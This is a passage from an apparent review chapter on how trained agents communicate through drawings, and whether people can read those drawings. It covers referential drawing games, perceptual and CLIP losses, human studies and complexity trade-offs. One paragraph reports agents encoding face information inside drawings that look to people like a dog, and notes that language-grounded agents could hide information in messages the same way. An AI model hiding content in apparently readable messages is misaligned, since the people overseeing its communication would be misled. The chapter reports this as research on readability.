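All the methods so far connect agents' messages to words, which somebody has to supply as labels, captions or examples. A drawing may not need those words, because it can be an iconic signal, one that resembles what it stands for. If the sender in the three-image game drew a recognisable dog, truck or apple instead of sending an arbitrary symbol, a newcomer could understand it at once. A drawing can also show a shape or an arrangement that has no name.

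Agents can invent arbitrary marks as easily as arbitrary words, so designers have to give them an incentive to draw pictures that resemble what they see.

### One round of the drawing game

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Learning to Draw*, trained pairs of agents to play a referential game with drawings. The sender sees a photograph and draws 20 straight black lines, and the receiver must pick the photograph from 100. A round works like this:

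1. The sender passes the photograph through most of VGG16, a vision network that has already learned to classify photographs. This part stays fixed during training. A trainable layer reduces its output to 64 numbers.
2. A small network turns these into 80 numbers between −1 and 1, which are the coordinates of both ends of each line.
3. A renderer turns the coordinates into an image.
4. The receiver passes the drawing and each photograph through the same vision network and some trainable layers, which turn each of them into a vector.
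5. The receiver scores each photograph by the dot product of its vector with the drawing's vector, and picks the one with the highest score.

If the right photograph has the score *x<sub>y</sub>* and the wrong ones have the scores *x<sub>j</sub>*, the game loss is

$$L_{\text{game}}=\sum_{j\neq y}\max(0,\;1-x_y+x_j).$$

If the right photograph scores 3 and two wrong ones score 2.5 and 1, the one that scores 2.5 adds 0.5 to the loss, and the one that scores 1 adds nothing because it is more than a point behind. The loss reaches zero once every wrong photograph is at least a point behind the right one.

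### A renderer that training can work through

To improve the sender, the training algorithm has to calculate how moving a line would change the loss. This is hard with an ordinary drawing program, which makes each pixel either black or white, so a tiny movement of a line usually changes no pixels. Tucker and colleagues faced the same problem when their speaker had to choose one prototype.

Mihai and Hare's solution is to let each line fade out at its edges. If *d* is the distance from a pixel to the nearest point on line *i*, the line darkens the pixel by

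$$R_i=\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.0005.$$

The pixel's brightness is the product of (1 − *R<sub>i</sub>*) over all the lines, where 1 is white and 0 is black.

If a line runs from (−0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0), the point on it nearest to a pixel at (0.2, 0.02) is directly below the pixel, at a distance of 0.02. This is about the width of one pixel in the agents' 96 × 96 images. *R* is then exp(−0.0004/0.0005) ≈ 0.45, and the pixel is a medium grey with a brightness of 0.55. If the line moves up by 0.01, *R* rises to 0.82 and the brightness falls to 0.18. A second line that darkens the same pixel by 0.17 would multiply its brightness by 0.83.

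Every small movement of a nearby line now changes the pixel a little, so the algorithm can trace its effect through the receiver's vision network to the scores and the loss. The effect fades quickly with distance. At a distance of 0.1, about five pixels, *R* is only 0.000000002, so training barely moves a line that far away towards a pixel that should be black.

### Marks that only the receiver can use

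Agents trained on the game loss alone became very successful at the game, but people couldn't make sense of their drawings. The receiver can learn to match a photograph of a dog with any marks that reliably accompany it, just as it can with invented words. Mihai and Hare later compared such drawings to hash codes, the strings of characters that computers use to identify files. Both agents started from the same fixed vision network when interpreting images, but this did not lead them to draw recognisable objects.

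In other versions of the game, the agents also had little need for a recognisable picture. When the sender could place only 10 dots, the receiver found the right photograph 75% of the time, although the dots meant nothing to a person. With 100 dots, outlines of objects started to appear, but success fell to 66%. Increasing the number of lines from 30 to 50 also made the drawings look more like the photographs, but success fell slightly, from 71% to 69%.

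People may not be able to read drawings that agents understand, even when those agents were trained separately. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) found that separately trained groups of agents could understand one another's sketches, but the sketches remained "highly abstract to the human eye".

### Comparing the drawing with the photograph

To make the drawings readable, Mihai and Hare added a perceptual loss, which penalises differences between a vision network's responses to the drawing and to the photograph. The network responds to edges, textures and shapes, some of which a drawing and a photograph can share. Comparing the two pixel by pixel would be of little use, since a line drawing, unlike a photograph, is mostly white.

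At each layer *l*, the network describes each of *N<sub>l</sub>* positions in an image with a vector. The program scales these vectors to length 1 and calculates

$$L_{\text{perceptual}}=\sum_{l}\frac{w_l}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l}\left\lVert \mathbf{s}_{l,k}-\mathbf{p}_{l,k}\right\rVert^2,$$

where **s** comes from the drawing, **p** comes from the photograph and *w<sub>l</sub>* is the weight of the layer. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(**s**, **p**), so a position where the cosine is 0.8 contributes 0.4. The perceptual loss therefore works much like LangGround's penalty, with features of a photograph in place of the embedding of a sentence. It doesn't require any new labels or examples from people.

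Mihai and Hare used five layers and also tested counting only one at a time. The drawings were unrecognisable with either of the first two layers, but showed increasingly clear structure with the later three. The agents' success rate ranged from 60% to 76% and didn't track readability, since the last layer gave the clearest structure and the lowest success rate.

Another experiment shows that a drawing doesn't necessarily mean what it looks like. The agents communicated about photographs of celebrities, but the additional loss pulled every drawing towards the same picture of a dog. They still identified the right faces, though less often than with the normal perceptual loss, so the sender must have encoded the differences between faces in details of the dog. A person would have recognised each drawing as a dog and learned nothing about the face. LangGround's agents could hide information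 in their messages in the same way.

### What six people recognised

Six people took the receiver's place in a pilot study. Each played 150 games, 30 in each of five settings, choosing from ten photographs every time. Several photographs could show the same kind of object in the original game, while each showed a different kind in the object game.

| Game and loss | Lines | Trained receiver | People: right photograph | People: right kind of object |
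|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, game loss only | 20 | 100% | 8% | 15% |
| Original, with perceptual loss | 20 | 93% | 38% | 56% |
| Original, with perceptual loss | 50 | 100% | 37% | 48% |
| Object, with perceptual loss | 20 | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Object, with perceptual loss | 50 | 90% | 39% | 39% |

Random guessing would pick the right photograph 10% of the time, so the perceptual loss made a large difference. People still chose the wrong photograph in more than 60% of games, though the trained receiver nearly always chose the right one.

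Mihai and Hare point out that people were better at recognising the kind of object than the specific photograph, even without the perceptual loss, but the kind is also easier to guess. The photographs came from ten equally common classes, so the target and nine random alternatives would include about 1.9 photographs of the right kind on average, and a random guess would get the kind right about 19% of the time. People scored 56% on drawings made with the perceptual loss, well above chance. They scored 15% on drawings made without it, which is no evidence that they recognised anything in them.

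The object game was meant to encourage drawings that represent a whole class. In one version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kind of object. The drawings became more alike within each class, and Mihai and Hare describe them as more like symbols. But with 20 lines, people recognised the kind of object in only about 15% of games, after a correction for guessing, compared with 45% in the original game. With 50 lines, the gap was much smaller, at 32% compared with 36%. Drawings can evidently become more consistent without becoming easier to recognise. Agents' pictures may also drift further towards symbols over repeated play.

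These comparisons are uncertain, because the drawings for each setting came from a single training run and all six people judged the same 30.

Another six people played the same games but learned the right answer after each one. The feedback led to a statistically significant improvement in accuracy only for the drawings made without the perceptual loss, from 8% to 14%. Thirty games may have been too few to learn the code in these drawings. People apparently relied on what they already knew about pictures to interpret the other drawings.

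### A vision network that has learned from captions

The perceptual loss can only encourage resemblances that the vision network detects. Standard VGG16 relies heavily on texture, which 20 black lines can hardly show. Mihai and Hare therefore tried a version trained on images with altered textures, which made it rely more on shape. Agents with either version could identify celebrity faces almost perfectly, but the drawings made with standard VGG16 all had much the same structure, while those made with the shape-based version showed hairstyles, glasses and hats.

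Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication*, replaced VGG16 with the vision network from CLIP, which had learned to match images with text. They also tested a loss that compares the drawing and the photograph only at the network's final layer. This loss alone does not produce drawings that look like the photograph, so the program makes four altered copies of each drawing by randomly tilting, resizing and cropping it, and compares all of them with the photograph. The shape of a horse is still recognisable after these changes, but marks that affect the network only when they are in exactly the right place probably stop working.

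Six people again chose from ten photographs, with 30 games for each type of agent. The table shows how often they picked the right photograph, with the figure for the right kind of object in brackets:

| Loss | VGG16 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | 8% (15%) | 6% (16%) |
| With perceptual loss at every layer | 38% (56%) | 45% (63%) |
| With comparison of altered drawings | 34% (49%) | 63% (83%) |

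CLIP alone didn't help, so a better vision network can't replace a reason to draw recognisably. The altered drawings helped only when combined with CLIP. Together they gave by far the most readable drawings, with little or no loss of accuracy between the agents, since the trained receiver was right in 97% of the same games.

The agents with CLIP also had a larger drawing network and saw larger images, but Mihai and Hare found that the same changes made little difference to agents with VGG16. The improvement more likely came from CLIP's training on captions, in which people mention what they notice in a picture. If so, human language contributed to these drawings even though neither the agents nor their human partners used any words.

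Mihai and Hare also tested what the drawings conveyed by having CLIP match each one with phrases such as "a drawing of a" followed by one of the ten classes. For drawings made with CLIP's own network, CLIP chose the right class 96–97% of the time with either additional loss. People recognised the right kind of object in 63% of these drawings with one loss and 83% with the other, a difference that CLIP's scores didn't reflect. Those scores were also biased, because training had adjusted the drawings to suit CLIP's network. For drawings made with VGG16, CLIP's scores ranked the two losses in the opposite order from people's.

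Someone who recognises only the class of object in a drawing misses part of the message. In a game with 100 photographs from ten classes, a drawing that conveyed only the class would lead to the right photograph about 10% of the time. The agents did far better, so their drawings contained more specific information. Mihai and Hare don't know whether the extra information was something a person could learn to see, such as the direction a horse was facing, or another kind of hash code.

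### Drawing over several rounds

In these games the receiver cannot ask for a clearer drawing. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Communication in Interactive Sketch Question Answering*, gave it a way to do so. Their sender sees an image but not the question, and their receiver sees a question about the image but not the image itself. The drawings consist of individual pixels, not strokes. Two rounds work as follows:

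1. The sender rates how important each pixel is and draws the highest-rated ones, up to a limit.
2. The receiver works out an answer from the drawing and calculates which areas had the most influence on its leading answers.
3. It sends these areas back as rectangles, each with a weight. The program divides an area's importance by its size, so that large rectangles don't dominate.
4. The sender multiplies its rating of each pixel by the weight of the rectangles around it, leaves out the pixels it has already drawn, and adds the best of the rest.
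5. The receiver answers again from the combined drawing.

If the sender rated one pixel 0.9 and another 0.4, but the rectangles around them have weights of 1 and 3, their weighted scores are 0.9 and 1.2, so the second pixel now comes first. The same image can therefore lead to different drawings for different questions. The receiver requested more detail around the people in the background when the question was what they were doing, and the area beneath a man when the question was what he was on top of.

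Lei and colleagues assess the system with three measures:

- **Accuracy** is how often the receiver answers correctly.
- **Complexity** is the number of pixels drawn plus five for every rectangle, since a rectangle takes four coordinates and a weight. Two rounds of 500 pixels with three rectangles in between would cost 1,015.
- **Interpretability** is how close the drawing is, according to CLIP, to a sketch of the same image by a separate drawing program. This program's sketches thus serve as the standard for what people can understand.

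A second round improved accuracy most when the total number of pixels was between 5% and 30% of the image. With fewer pixels, the initial drawing was too poor for the receiver to tell what was missing, and with more, the drawing already contained most of what mattered. A third round added little.

Twelve people rated drawings by three versions of the sender on a scale from 0 (fully understandable) to 1 (impossible to understand). The version trained only for accuracy scored 0.998, the one trained only for interpretability scored 0.478, and a compromise between them scored 0.600. The versions ranked in the same order on CLIP's measure. The compromise's rating is closer to impossible than to fully understandable, although Lei and colleagues describe it as interpretable.

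They also had ten people answer questions from the drawings, using 300 pairs of images and questions:

| Type of question | People | Trained receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 66% | 70% |
| Number | 40% | 26% |
| Other | 29% | 38% |

People could clearly do some of the task without the receiver's training, and they were better at counting. It is harder to say how much they learned from the drawings, because random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and common sense suggests answers to many of the others. A comparison with people who saw only the questions would have settled this.

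### Nobody drew for these agents

In all three studies, people only looked at the agents' drawings. Neither Mihai and Hare nor Lei and colleagues tested whether a trained receiver could understand a drawing made by a person. A person could easily use Lei and colleagues' rectangles to ask a sender for more detail, but the researchers tested only people's answers.

Human drawings might not work with Mihai and Hare's receivers, which had only ever seen straight lines placed by their partner in positions that matched a particular photograph. A person asked to draw a horse would probably draw a typical one from memory, using curves and putting it in the middle of the page.

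The agents also did badly with unfamiliar photographs. When Mihai and Hare tested agents trained on celebrity faces with photographs of animals and vehicles, success fell from nearly 100% to 16% or 30%, depending on the vision network. This was still better than chance, but the senders kept drawing faces. A receiver with the CLIP network might do better with human drawings, since CLIP must have been trained on many kinds of pictures, but this would need testing.

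### Programs that learned from human drawings

Clark, Salvador and colleagues (2021), in *Iconary*, did test both directions, with programs that had learned from over 55,000 games between people. One player illustrates a phrase by arranging icons from a library of 1,205, and the other guesses it. The drawer can revise the picture after wrong guesses. One program drew and another guessed, each with human partners, in 300 games per role and type of phrase:

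| Phrases | Person draws, program guesses | Program draws, person guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Only words from the training games | 96% | 68% |
| With words absent from the training games | 63% | 42% |

People had more success drawing for a program than interpreting a program's drawings. With unfamiliar words, the guessing program did about 9 percentage points better than the average human guesser, while the drawing program was 21 points behind the best human players. In almost a third of its failures, the drawing program drew nothing for the unfamiliar word.

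The pictures often depended on shared knowledge as well as resemblance. For "origami", the drawing program used icons for sushi, turning and paper. The sushi presumably stood for Japan. The guessing program received the name of each icon as text, so it did not have to recognise any shapes.

*Iconary* is good evidence that people and programs can communicate through pictures in both directions, but its programs learned a human way of communicating rather than inventing their own. Clark and colleagues still did not let the programs play each other, because two programs could often win with drawings that people would not understand.

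*SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 freehand sketches that people had made in 4 to 32 seconds, and compared how people and 17 vision networks labelled them. Both did better with more detailed sketches, but the networks' successes and mistakes differed from people's at every level of detail. A person sending a sketch to a network may therefore be wrong to assume that it will understand whatever another person would.

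Almost 1,500 people labelled sketches by CLIPasso, a program that adjusts curves until CLIP responds to them much as it does to a photograph. They recognised these sketches about as often as human sketches with a similar level of detail. When the sketches had few strokes, however, people labelled CLIPasso's differently from human sketches of the same object. Agents that have to communicate with as few strokes as possible would be drawing at the level of detail where CLIPasso's sketches and human sketches differ most.

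### Drawing with current models

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 let people draw for a model, but none of these systems invented its own way of drawing. In *AI Drawing Partner* (2025), a person and a program take turns on the same canvas. The program tries to recognise the person's drawing and, if its confidence is at least 30%, draws a related object. *CommSketch* (2026) has a model interpret people's sketches of toasters, with or without spoken comments. *Inkitiate* (2026) lets people start and direct an agent with pen marks and handwriting.

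Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) report in *O3SLM* that large vision-language models still had difficulty understanding freehand sketches. They attribute this mainly to the lack of a large collection that combines sketches, photographs and written instructions.

In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) gave 14 models a canvas with a simple shape and asked them to turn it into the most original drawing they could. Twelve people rated each drawing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' drawings averaged 0.45 for recognisability, compared with 0.53 for human drawings from the same kind of task. Four models beat the human average, led by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 0.73. These scores are an imperfect measure of communication because the raters judged whether they could see a recognisable object or scene, not whether it was what the model had meant to draw.

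The researchers had not asked the models to make their drawings recognisable. When they told one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, that a viewer should be able to identify the subject without being told, its score rose from 0.35 to 0.52. Adding that sentence to the prompt closed most of the gap between the model's score and people's, whereas Mihai and Hare needed an additional loss to get recognisable drawings from their agents.

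## Whether drawings stay readable to newcomers

A newcomer who has seen a theatre should understand a drawing that resembles one. But partners who keep drawing the same things need the resemblance less and less. Fay and Ellison (2013), in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations*, describe two players in a drawing game who at first drew a theatre with a stage, curtains, actors and an audience. By their sixth game they drew a line and two circles, and still understood each other. If agents do the same, their drawings may become as hard for outsiders to read as any other invented code.

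### People who draw the same things repeatedly

In *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication*, Fay, Garrod and colleagues (2003) had pairs play a game like Pictionary with a list of 16 concepts, some easy to confuse, such as theatre, drama and soap opera. One player drew 12 of the concepts without letters or speech, and the other matched each drawing to a concept on the list. They played six times, swapping roles. Some pairs stood side by side at a whiteboard, while others had a barrier between them and saw only finished drawings. Other participants drew alone, for a partner who would supposedly see the drawings later.

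The pairs' drawings became simpler from game to game, but people who drew alone made theirs more complex. Partners identified 81% of the drawings in the first game and 95% in the fifth. Sixteen outsiders, choosing from the same list, identified 70% of the early drawings and 68% of the late ones. Late drawings were harder for outsiders to identify only when the pair had worked side by side.

*Foundations of representation* (2007), a later set of experiments by the same group, also found that repetition alone does not turn pictures into symbols. It attributes the change to feedback between partners, which lets them rely on their memory of how they used a drawing instead of on what it shows.

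Newcomers can learn such symbols by watching. In Caldwell and Smith (2012), *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, groups of four used a black pen to communicate colours, and after each round a new person replaced the most experienced member. One group first drew Tinky Winky, a purple character from children's television, to mean purple. Within a few rounds the drawing no longer looked like him, but the group still understood it. In the final test, the most experienced guessers identified 45 of 48 drawings from their own groups. Newcomers were wrong about half the time, as were experienced guessers shown another group's drawings.

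Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2023), in *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*, used chairs, which have an obvious shape to draw, unlike colours and soap operas. This makes their experiment more like the agents' games with photographs. Viewers had to pick the right chair from four similar ones. Over eight rounds, their accuracy rose from 76% to 90% while the drawings used fewer strokes. The remaining strokes tended to show whatever distinguished the chair from the others, such as an unusual backrest, so the drawings did not drift towards arbitrary marks.

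Even so, seeing a pair's earlier drawings helped newcomers read its later ones. Hawkins and colleagues showed the finished drawings to new viewers, who saw either one pair's drawings in order or a mixture from many pairs. Accuracy rose by 15.8 percentage points in the first group and 5.6 in the second. Both groups had equal practice, so the difference must have come from getting used to one person's way of drawing.

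### Larger groups and contact with outsiders

Someone who draws for several partners can rely less on a history shared with any one of them. Fay and Ellison compared drawings from pairs with drawings from groups of eight, whose members played in pairs and changed partners. Newcomers had to identify each drawing correctly three times in a row. For early drawings, this took about 3.6 attempts when they came from pairs and 3.5 when they came from groups. For late drawings, it took 4.3 and 3.9. Both kinds had become harder to read, but the change was smaller for the groups' drawings. One group ended up drawing a bone for "museum", which is as simple as the line and two circles but easier to guess.

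*Style of pictorial representation is shaped by intergroup contact* (Granito, Tehrani and colleagues, 2019) compared isolated groups of three, groups of three whose members sometimes played with people from other groups, and closed groups of nine. Outsiders were about 38 percentage points more likely to understand drawings from the groups with outside contact than from the isolated groups of three. The groups of nine did no better than the isolated groups of three, so size alone did not help. After failing to make themselves understood by strangers, people in the contact groups went back to recognisable pictures, and eventually used these with their regular partners too.

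The results may differ because seven people watched every round in the groups of nine, so everyone knew the history of every drawing, while each new partner in the groups of eight had missed most of it. Granito and colleagues' result is only suggestive, because they had just two sets of nine people in each condition, but it fits the idea that drawings stay readable when the drawer has to communicate with people who don't know the drawings' history.

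### A game that rewards stopping early

In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents simplify their drawings as people do. Their senders could draw recognisably before the game began, unlike Mihai and Hare's agents, which had to learn. One network turned a photograph into a sketch, and another, trained on human sketches, copied that sketch stroke by stroke.

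Each game works as follows:

1. The sender sees a photograph, and the receiver sees three others, one of which shows the same kind of object.
2. The sender draws five strokes.
3. The receiver compares the canvas with the three photographs and with the previous canvas. It tends to wait if the new canvas is most like the old one, and otherwise picks a photograph.
4. If the receiver waits, the sender adds five more strokes, up to seven times in all.
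5. Both agents get 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, multiplied by 0.85 for every time the receiver waited.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and waiting for five more strokes multiplies the score by 0.85. If the receiver is 70% sure, answering now earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If five more strokes would make it 80% sure, waiting earns 0.85 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.51, so it should wait. If it is already 90% sure and more strokes would make it only 95% sure, it should answer now, because answering earns 0.8 and waiting earns 0.765. Since waiting lowers the score, the sender does best to draw the most informative strokes first.

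Qiu and colleagues compared this game with versions that removed one feature at a time. The table shows the receiver's accuracy, with the average number of five-stroke turns in brackets:

| Version | Familiar photographs | New photographs, familiar classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | 98% (1.0) | 70% (2.4) | 39% (3.8) |
| Receiver must wait for all seven turns | 86% (7) | 68% (7) | 38% (7) |
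| Sender can't change how it draws | 99.6% (2.4) | 72% (3.8) | 45% (4.8) |
| Only one turn | 23% (1) | 14% (1) | 10% (1) |
| Sender can't change, receiver must wait | 99% (7) | 77% (7) | 48% (7) |

In the full game, agents needed about five strokes for familiar photographs, but drew almost four times as many for unfamiliar kinds of object. People also go back to more detailed drawings when they meet a new partner.

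### Three measures of a drawing

Qiu and colleagues used these games to measure three properties:

- **Iconicity** is how much a drawing resembles what it stands for. They measured it by the receiver's accuracy on new photographs and new classes.
- **Symbolicity** is how easily a newcomer can sort the drawings into categories. They trained the last layer of VGG16 on 70% of the final drawings and tested it on the rest.
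- **Semanticity** is whether drawings of related things are alike. They compared distances between drawings, as the trained VGG16 represented them, with distances between the embeddings of the category names.

Iconicity was highest when the sender kept its original way of drawing and used all seven turns. Among the versions in which the sender could change, the full game did slightly better than the one without early stopping, and the one-turn version failed altogether. The full game's result for new classes is weak, however, because its 39% is not far above the 33% that a receiver would score by always picking one of the three photographs at random. Qiu and colleagues give chance as 25%, apparently because they count "wait" as a fourth option.

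The full game produced the highest symbolicity. VGG16 classified these drawings more accurately than the original photographs because the sender had learned to draw each category consistently. The sender gave rabbits long ears and giraffes a long vertical neck, even when the giraffe in the photograph had lowered its head. But it also drew a single line on the right for a pig and three vertical lines for a horse. A newcomer could learn these from examples, as VGG16 did, but would be unlikely to guess them.

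Semanticity was 0.43 in the full game and between 0.31 and 0.41 in versions that lacked at least one feature but in which the agents still adapted to the game as designed. The original drawings scored highest, at 0.55, although Qiu and colleagues write that the full game preserved this property better. After training, cows, deer, horses and camels were still close together and far from burgers and apples.

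None of this shows whether an outsider can understand the drawings at first sight. No people took part in the tests. The receiver in the iconicity test had trained with the sender, and the newcomer in the symbolicity test was a program that learned from about seven labelled drawings per category.

### Sixteen groups that never met

Kim tested agents on complete strangers. The measure, zero-shot mutual intelligibility, is how often a receiver understands a sender from a group with which its own group has had no contact. For *M* groups of *N* agents, it is

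$$\text{ZMI}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)N^2}\sum_{g\neq g'}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{n'=1}^{N}P(\text{correct}\mid \text{sender } n \text{ in } g,\ \text{receiver } n' \text{ in } g').$$

This is the average success rate over every pairing of a sender and a receiver from different groups. Group A may understand group B better than B understands A, so the two directions count separately. With 16 groups, there are 16 × 15 = 240 combinations.

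Every agent could both draw and interpret drawings, and trained with all members of its own group, including itself. The sender drew 20 lines, and the receiver chose among ten images, one from each class. The correct image was a different example of the same digit or kind of object as the sender's. The agents trained only on success in the game, with no perceptual loss. Kim stopped training once a group reached a fixed accuracy among its own members, so that groups of different sizes were equally good at the game when they met strangers.

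| Images | Accuracy within groups | Between groups of one | Between the largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 22.9% | 89.8% (256 agents) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 60% | 15.7% | 46.0% (64 agents) |

Random guessing would score 10%. Strangers from the largest groups kept 94% of the within-group advantage over that baseline on digits and 72% on photographs. For groups of one, the figures were 15% and 11%. The median for digits in the largest groups was 97.4%, well above the mean, so a minority of combinations must have done much worse.

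The improvement also appeared with photographs of faces, with 10 or 30 lines instead of 20, and with five candidates instead of ten. Making the networks more than four times as large did not help when each agent still played only with itself.

### Why both sides need variety

A sender with only one partner can exploit that partner's quirks. If the receiver happens to read a mark in the top left corner as a 7, the sender can draw a mark there. Adding more senders doesn't solve this, because they can all learn the same trick, and giving one sender many receivers doesn't either, because each receiver can learn that sender's odd way of drawing a 7. Kim tried both arrangements, and understanding between agents that hadn't played together improved much more slowly than when every agent played with every other.

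Training time also suggests that the agents learned a shared code. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, so going from 64 to 256 agents would increase it about fourfold, even though the number of possible pairings rises 16-fold. Agents that had to learn a separate code for each partner would probably have needed much more time.

Variety within a group does not fully explain why separate groups came to agree, because one large group could still settle on a mark in the top left corner and another on a mark in the bottom right. If the agents used arbitrary symbols, those from different groups would be expected to do no better than chance, whatever the size of their groups, as in the three-image game. Kim did not train such agents for comparison, but drawings differ from arbitrary symbols in that some marks resemble the image more than others.

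To measure resemblance, Kim trained other senders using only a perceptual loss and took their sketches as a standard. Drawings from larger groups were closer to this standard. As group size increased, drawings also varied more within each group and less between groups, until two agents from the same group drew about as differently as two from different groups. Strangers better understood agents whose drawings were closer to the standard, with correlations between distance and understanding of −0.50 to −0.74. But these correlations cover agents from groups of different sizes, so a larger group could have improved both resemblance and understanding without one causing the other. Varying resemblance while keeping group size fixed would be a better test.

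### Strangers who are still machines

Kim judged that even the largest groups' sketches look highly abstract to people. Kim looked at the sketches but didn't have people play the game, so how much a person could understand is unknown. Still, an agent can understand a stranger's drawing at first sight when a person probably can't, so readability to agents differs from readability to people. People who argue from resemblance tend to treat the two as one.

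The strangers in this experiment came from groups that all used the same network design, learned from the same images and drew with the same number of lines. They could therefore converge on features that such networks pick up easily but people do not. The experiment also used a vision network to measure resemblance, and drawings can score higher on that measure without becoming recognisable to a person.

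Kim concludes that larger groups alone will probably not be enough to produce drawings people can read. Granito and colleagues' experiment suggests another approach, because people in it kept their drawings readable to the outsiders they had to reach. Agents would have a similar reason to stay readable to people if, during training, they drew for human partners or for a network that judged pictures much as people do. CLIP partly served as such a network for Mihai and Hare's agents.

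## What readability costs in performance

Making messages readable usually gives agents something to learn besides the task, and researchers disagree about how this affects performance. Du and colleagues describe a "fundamental trilemma" among task performance, efficient messages and readability. But Toquebiau and colleagues found that agents that learned a few words did better than agents that invented their own messages.

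Both sides can be right, because training often misses the best possible code. Chauhan and Bera's robot arms, for example, did far better with a hand-written code than with a learned code of the same size. Requiring a code to be readable can't raise the best possible reward, since it only rules codes out. But it may still improve results, even if it excludes some good codes, if it steers agents away from bad ones.

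### Utility, informativeness and complexity

In *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) distinguish three properties of a code. Utility is the reward the agents earn by using it. Informativeness is how accurately a listener can work out what the speaker saw, whatever the task. Complexity is how many bits of information the messages convey about what the speaker saw.

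Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, give the example of a passenger who has only two words to tell an inattentive driver the steering wheel's angle. If all that matters is driving straight, the best two words mean "straight" and "veering". Two words convey the angle most accurately when each covers half the circle, such as left and right, but then the driver can't tell whether the car is going straight. These two goals conflict largely because complexity is limited, since a third word would remove most of the conflict.

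The information bottleneck is a principle for balancing complexity against informativeness. Earlier research had found that human languages come close to the best possible balance, each conveying nearly as much as its complexity allows. Tucker and colleagues added utility and trained agents to maximise

$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[U(x,y)]-\lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(m_x\,\Vert\,\hat m_c)\right]-\lambda_C\,I(x;c).$$

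Here *x* is what the speaker sees, *c* is its message and *y* is the listener's action. The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's belief about what it saw and the belief a listener would form from the message. The third is the complexity in bits, and the three λs are weights. In practice, a decoder network reconstructs the speaker's input from the message, and its squared error replaces the divergence.

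Suppose the targets are at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line and are equally common:

| Code | Complexity | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A message for each target | 2 bits | 0 |
| One message for 0 and 1, another for 10 and 11 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| The same message for all | 0 bits | 25.25 |

If λ<sub>I</sub> is 1 and the reward is ignored, the second code beats the first once λ<sub>C</sub> exceeds 0.25, and silence beats both only once λ<sub>C</sub> exceeds 25. As λ<sub>C</sub> rises, agents should therefore give up small distinctions long before large ones, unless the reward depends on a small one.

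### From a colour to a stored vector

The training method is called VQ-VIB, for Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck. Like Tucker and colleagues' earlier prototypes, its messages come from a fixed set of vectors whose positions training can adjust. In this invented example, the speaker sees a reddish orange and has three stored vectors, (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2):

1. The speaker's network turns the colour into an average position, (0.9, 0.2), and a standard deviation, 0.3 in each direction.
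2. It picks a random point from the bell curve around that position, say (1.1, 0.1).
3. It measures the distance from this point to each stored vector, which gives about 1.10, 0.91 and 2.20.
4. It sends the nearest vector, (2, 0).

The speaker would always send (0, 0) for this colour without the noise, but the noise makes it send (2, 0) about 37% of the time, much as a person might call the colour either "red" or "orange".

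The noise also gives training a way to reduce complexity. The penalty measures how far the bell curve in step 1 is from a standard one, centred at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1. Here the penalty is about 2.8 bits. Widening the noise to a standard deviation of 1 would cut it to 0.6 bits, but the speaker would confuse neighbouring messages more often. If the network used the standard curve for every colour, the penalty would be zero and the messages would carry no information about the colour.

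### What changing the weights did

In one test, a speaker saw a target and a listener had to go there. As Tucker and colleagues gradually raised the weight on complexity, the speaker used fewer messages, each covering a larger area, and the agents earned less. The number of stored vectors stayed the same, so the designers didn't have to fix the working vocabulary in advance, whereas Li and colleagues did have to fix it for their map.

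With no penalty for complexity, raising the weight on informativeness helped agents learn faster and earn more reward, whichever type of message they used. But Lin and colleagues had earlier found that adding reward to autoencoder training often made results worse, so combining informativeness and reward doesn't always help.

The researchers then had agents play a referential game with 330 colours and compared their codes with colour naming in 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. The scores below measure how much each human language differs, on average, from the most similar artificial code, so lower is better:

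| Type of code | Difference from human colour naming |
|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, all three terms | 0.16 |
| One-hot, all three terms | 0.16 |
| VQ-VIB, reward only | 0.42 |
| Calculated optimum for informativeness and complexity, ignoring reward | 0.18 |

One-hot messages showed as much resemblance as VQ-VIB messages, so the resemblance came from the training goals and not from arranging the messages in a space. The arrangement did help VQ-VIB agents perform better on the task at the same complexity. In the 2025 paper, one-hot agents scored 0.42, but they were trained without the informativeness and complexity terms.

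The gap between 0.16 and 0.42 probably exaggerates how unnatural the reward-only codes were. Agents whose complexity changed during training produced a range of codes, so each human language had many chances of a close match. The reward-only agents all ended up with similar codes, which gave each language fewer chances.

### Sending a word through a linear map

A code that divides colours as people do is still unreadable if nobody knows which vector means red. One solution is to fit a linear map between messages and word embeddings. In the earlier example, "cat" was at (4, 3), "dog" at (3, 4) and "truck" at (4, −3). Suppose an agent's messages for them are the same vectors turned by 90 degrees: (−3, 4), (−4, 3) and (3, 4). A person who knows only the pairs for the cat and the dog can work out the matrix that turns words into messages:

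$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A\begin{pmatrix}4\\-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

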